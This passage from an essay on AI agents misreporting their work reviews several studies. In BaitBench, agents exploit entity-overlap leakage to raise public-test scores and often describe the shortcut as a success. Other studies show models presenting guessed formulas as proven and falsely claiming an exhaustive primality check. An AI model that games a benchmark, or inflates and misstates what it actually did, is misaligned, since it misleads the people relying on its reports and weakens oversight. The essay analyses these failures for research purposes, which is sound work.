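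Like the experiments that added hints to multiple-choice questions, AISI's replay changes the prompt but not the training, so it can't show whether training caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't test this, because it was outside the scope of their investigation and would require detailed information about the training process.

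### What agents write when they cheat

False claims about finished work are a more everyday problem. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents' write-ups had overstated the results of their research. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the recurring failures of a GPT-5 research agent. The agent beat the baselines it had been given in only 1 of 15 runs. An inflated write-up, like an inflated rating of a software patch, could come from ignorance, habit, misreport or a false belief. Knowing what the agent had noticed about its own method helps narrow down the cause.

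*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the correct reason for a good score was known in advance. Agents had to predict values in a table and improve their score on a public test. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, whose values shared a fixed offset that couldn't be predicted from the other columns. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up the offset instead of predicting the values. A hidden test used new entities, for which the lookup was useless. Two other tasks contained near-duplicate rows or no real pattern.

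Seven frontier agents completed 1,258 runs between them. On average, the two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating, and they agreed on 681. Another model then read what the agents had written in those 681 runs:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 42.7% |
| Explicitly questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
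| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first two rows cover 404 runs in which the agent had identified the shortcut or doubted the method. The paper also gives a figure of 92.4% for runs with "at least some awareness", but this includes general remarks about overfitting, which a careful analyst might make about any model.

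An error is sincere only if the agent doesn't know what is wrong with its result. If the agent writes that its score depends on leaked information and submits the solution anyway, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The agent might have written this only in the final write-up, after it had settled on its method, but an inflated claim in the write-up is what needs explaining.

The two kinds of remark support different conclusions. The 113 runs with explicit doubts are the best evidence against sincere error, but they may not involve much deception, since an agent that discloses the flaw has warned its reader. In the other 291 runs, the agent knew how the shortcut worked but may have considered it legitimate. The basic instructions described the goal as a "simple" one of getting the best score. They prohibited using the test answers directly but didn't mention looking up entities. The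 reported score was true, but like the shopping assistant's paltering, it could mislead a reader about how well the method would work on new data.

In half of the runs, a rule closed this loophole by telling agents that gains from leakage, duplicates or entity overlap did not count as success and that they should report any such problem. Cheating fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Prasad and colleagues then examined 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent cheated both with and without the rule. With the rule, explicit doubts about validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5% of runs, and descriptions of the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. The rule changed what these agents wrote about the shortcut but didn't stop them from submitting it, much as the edited summaries changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct.

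Silence is much harder to interpret. Agents had no general duty to write down everything they noticed, and the instructions asked for a final explanation of only two to four sentences. An agent that expects a reward for its score also has little reason to mention a flaw. Suppose 80% of cheating agents know about the shortcut, 60% of those mention it, and agents that don't know never do. Among the silent agents, 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.20), or about 62%, would still know. Silence should lower our estimate from 80% to 62%, which is a long way from showing that the error was sincere. (The 80% and 60% are invented.)

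BaitBench measures finished agents, so it can't show why they cheat. Training on test scores is an obvious possible cause, but a model could also have learned from public machine-learning competitions that people exploit leaks to climb a leaderboard.

### A conjecture waiting for a training run

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about this gap. It studies models that reach the right answer to a science problem without deriving it, for instance by guessing a formula and checking a few cases. One model wrote that the maximum length of a certain tour was "known" to follow a formula, tested the formula on three small examples and gave no proof. Another wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867.

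A panel of AI judges, calibrated against the verdicts of experts with PhDs, found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The true rates are probably higher, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts identified.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that this happens because RLVR usually rewards a matching final answer. Guessing and checking then always beats giving up, and a lucky answer earns the same reward as a derived one. They offer this explanation "without claiming causality" and name a controlled training ablation as the natural next step. Kalai and colleagues make much the same argument about guessing on tests.

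Their other results can't take its place. Across successive versions, the share of shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% in GPT models and from 20.7% to 13.4% in Gemini models. In Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. These declines don't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of shortcuts, even if developers were using more of it. Newer models solve more problems properly and so have less need to guess, and developers may have changed the reward, the data and much else between versions.

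The researchers also tried different prompts, the strictest of which told models to commit to a method, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. The share of problems with a correct answer reached by a shortcut fell from 6.8% to 2.0%, while the share with a properly derived correct answer fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models therefore seem to have been partly able to tell a guess from a derivation, which counts against ignorance as the whole explanation. The prompt may also have changed how they attempted the problems, so the figures don't measure that ability directly.

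An objective ablation would train one copy of a model with a reward for the final answer alone and another with a reward that also requires a valid derivation. If only the first copy learned to present guesses as known results, the answer-only reward would be the cause. Wei and colleagues did something similar for factual questions when they changed the reward for "I don't know". For science problems, a reward that requires a valid derivation is harder to build. A program can compare final answers but can't easily check whether the reasoning establishes them, and a judge that misses 39% of shortcuts would reward the ones it missed.
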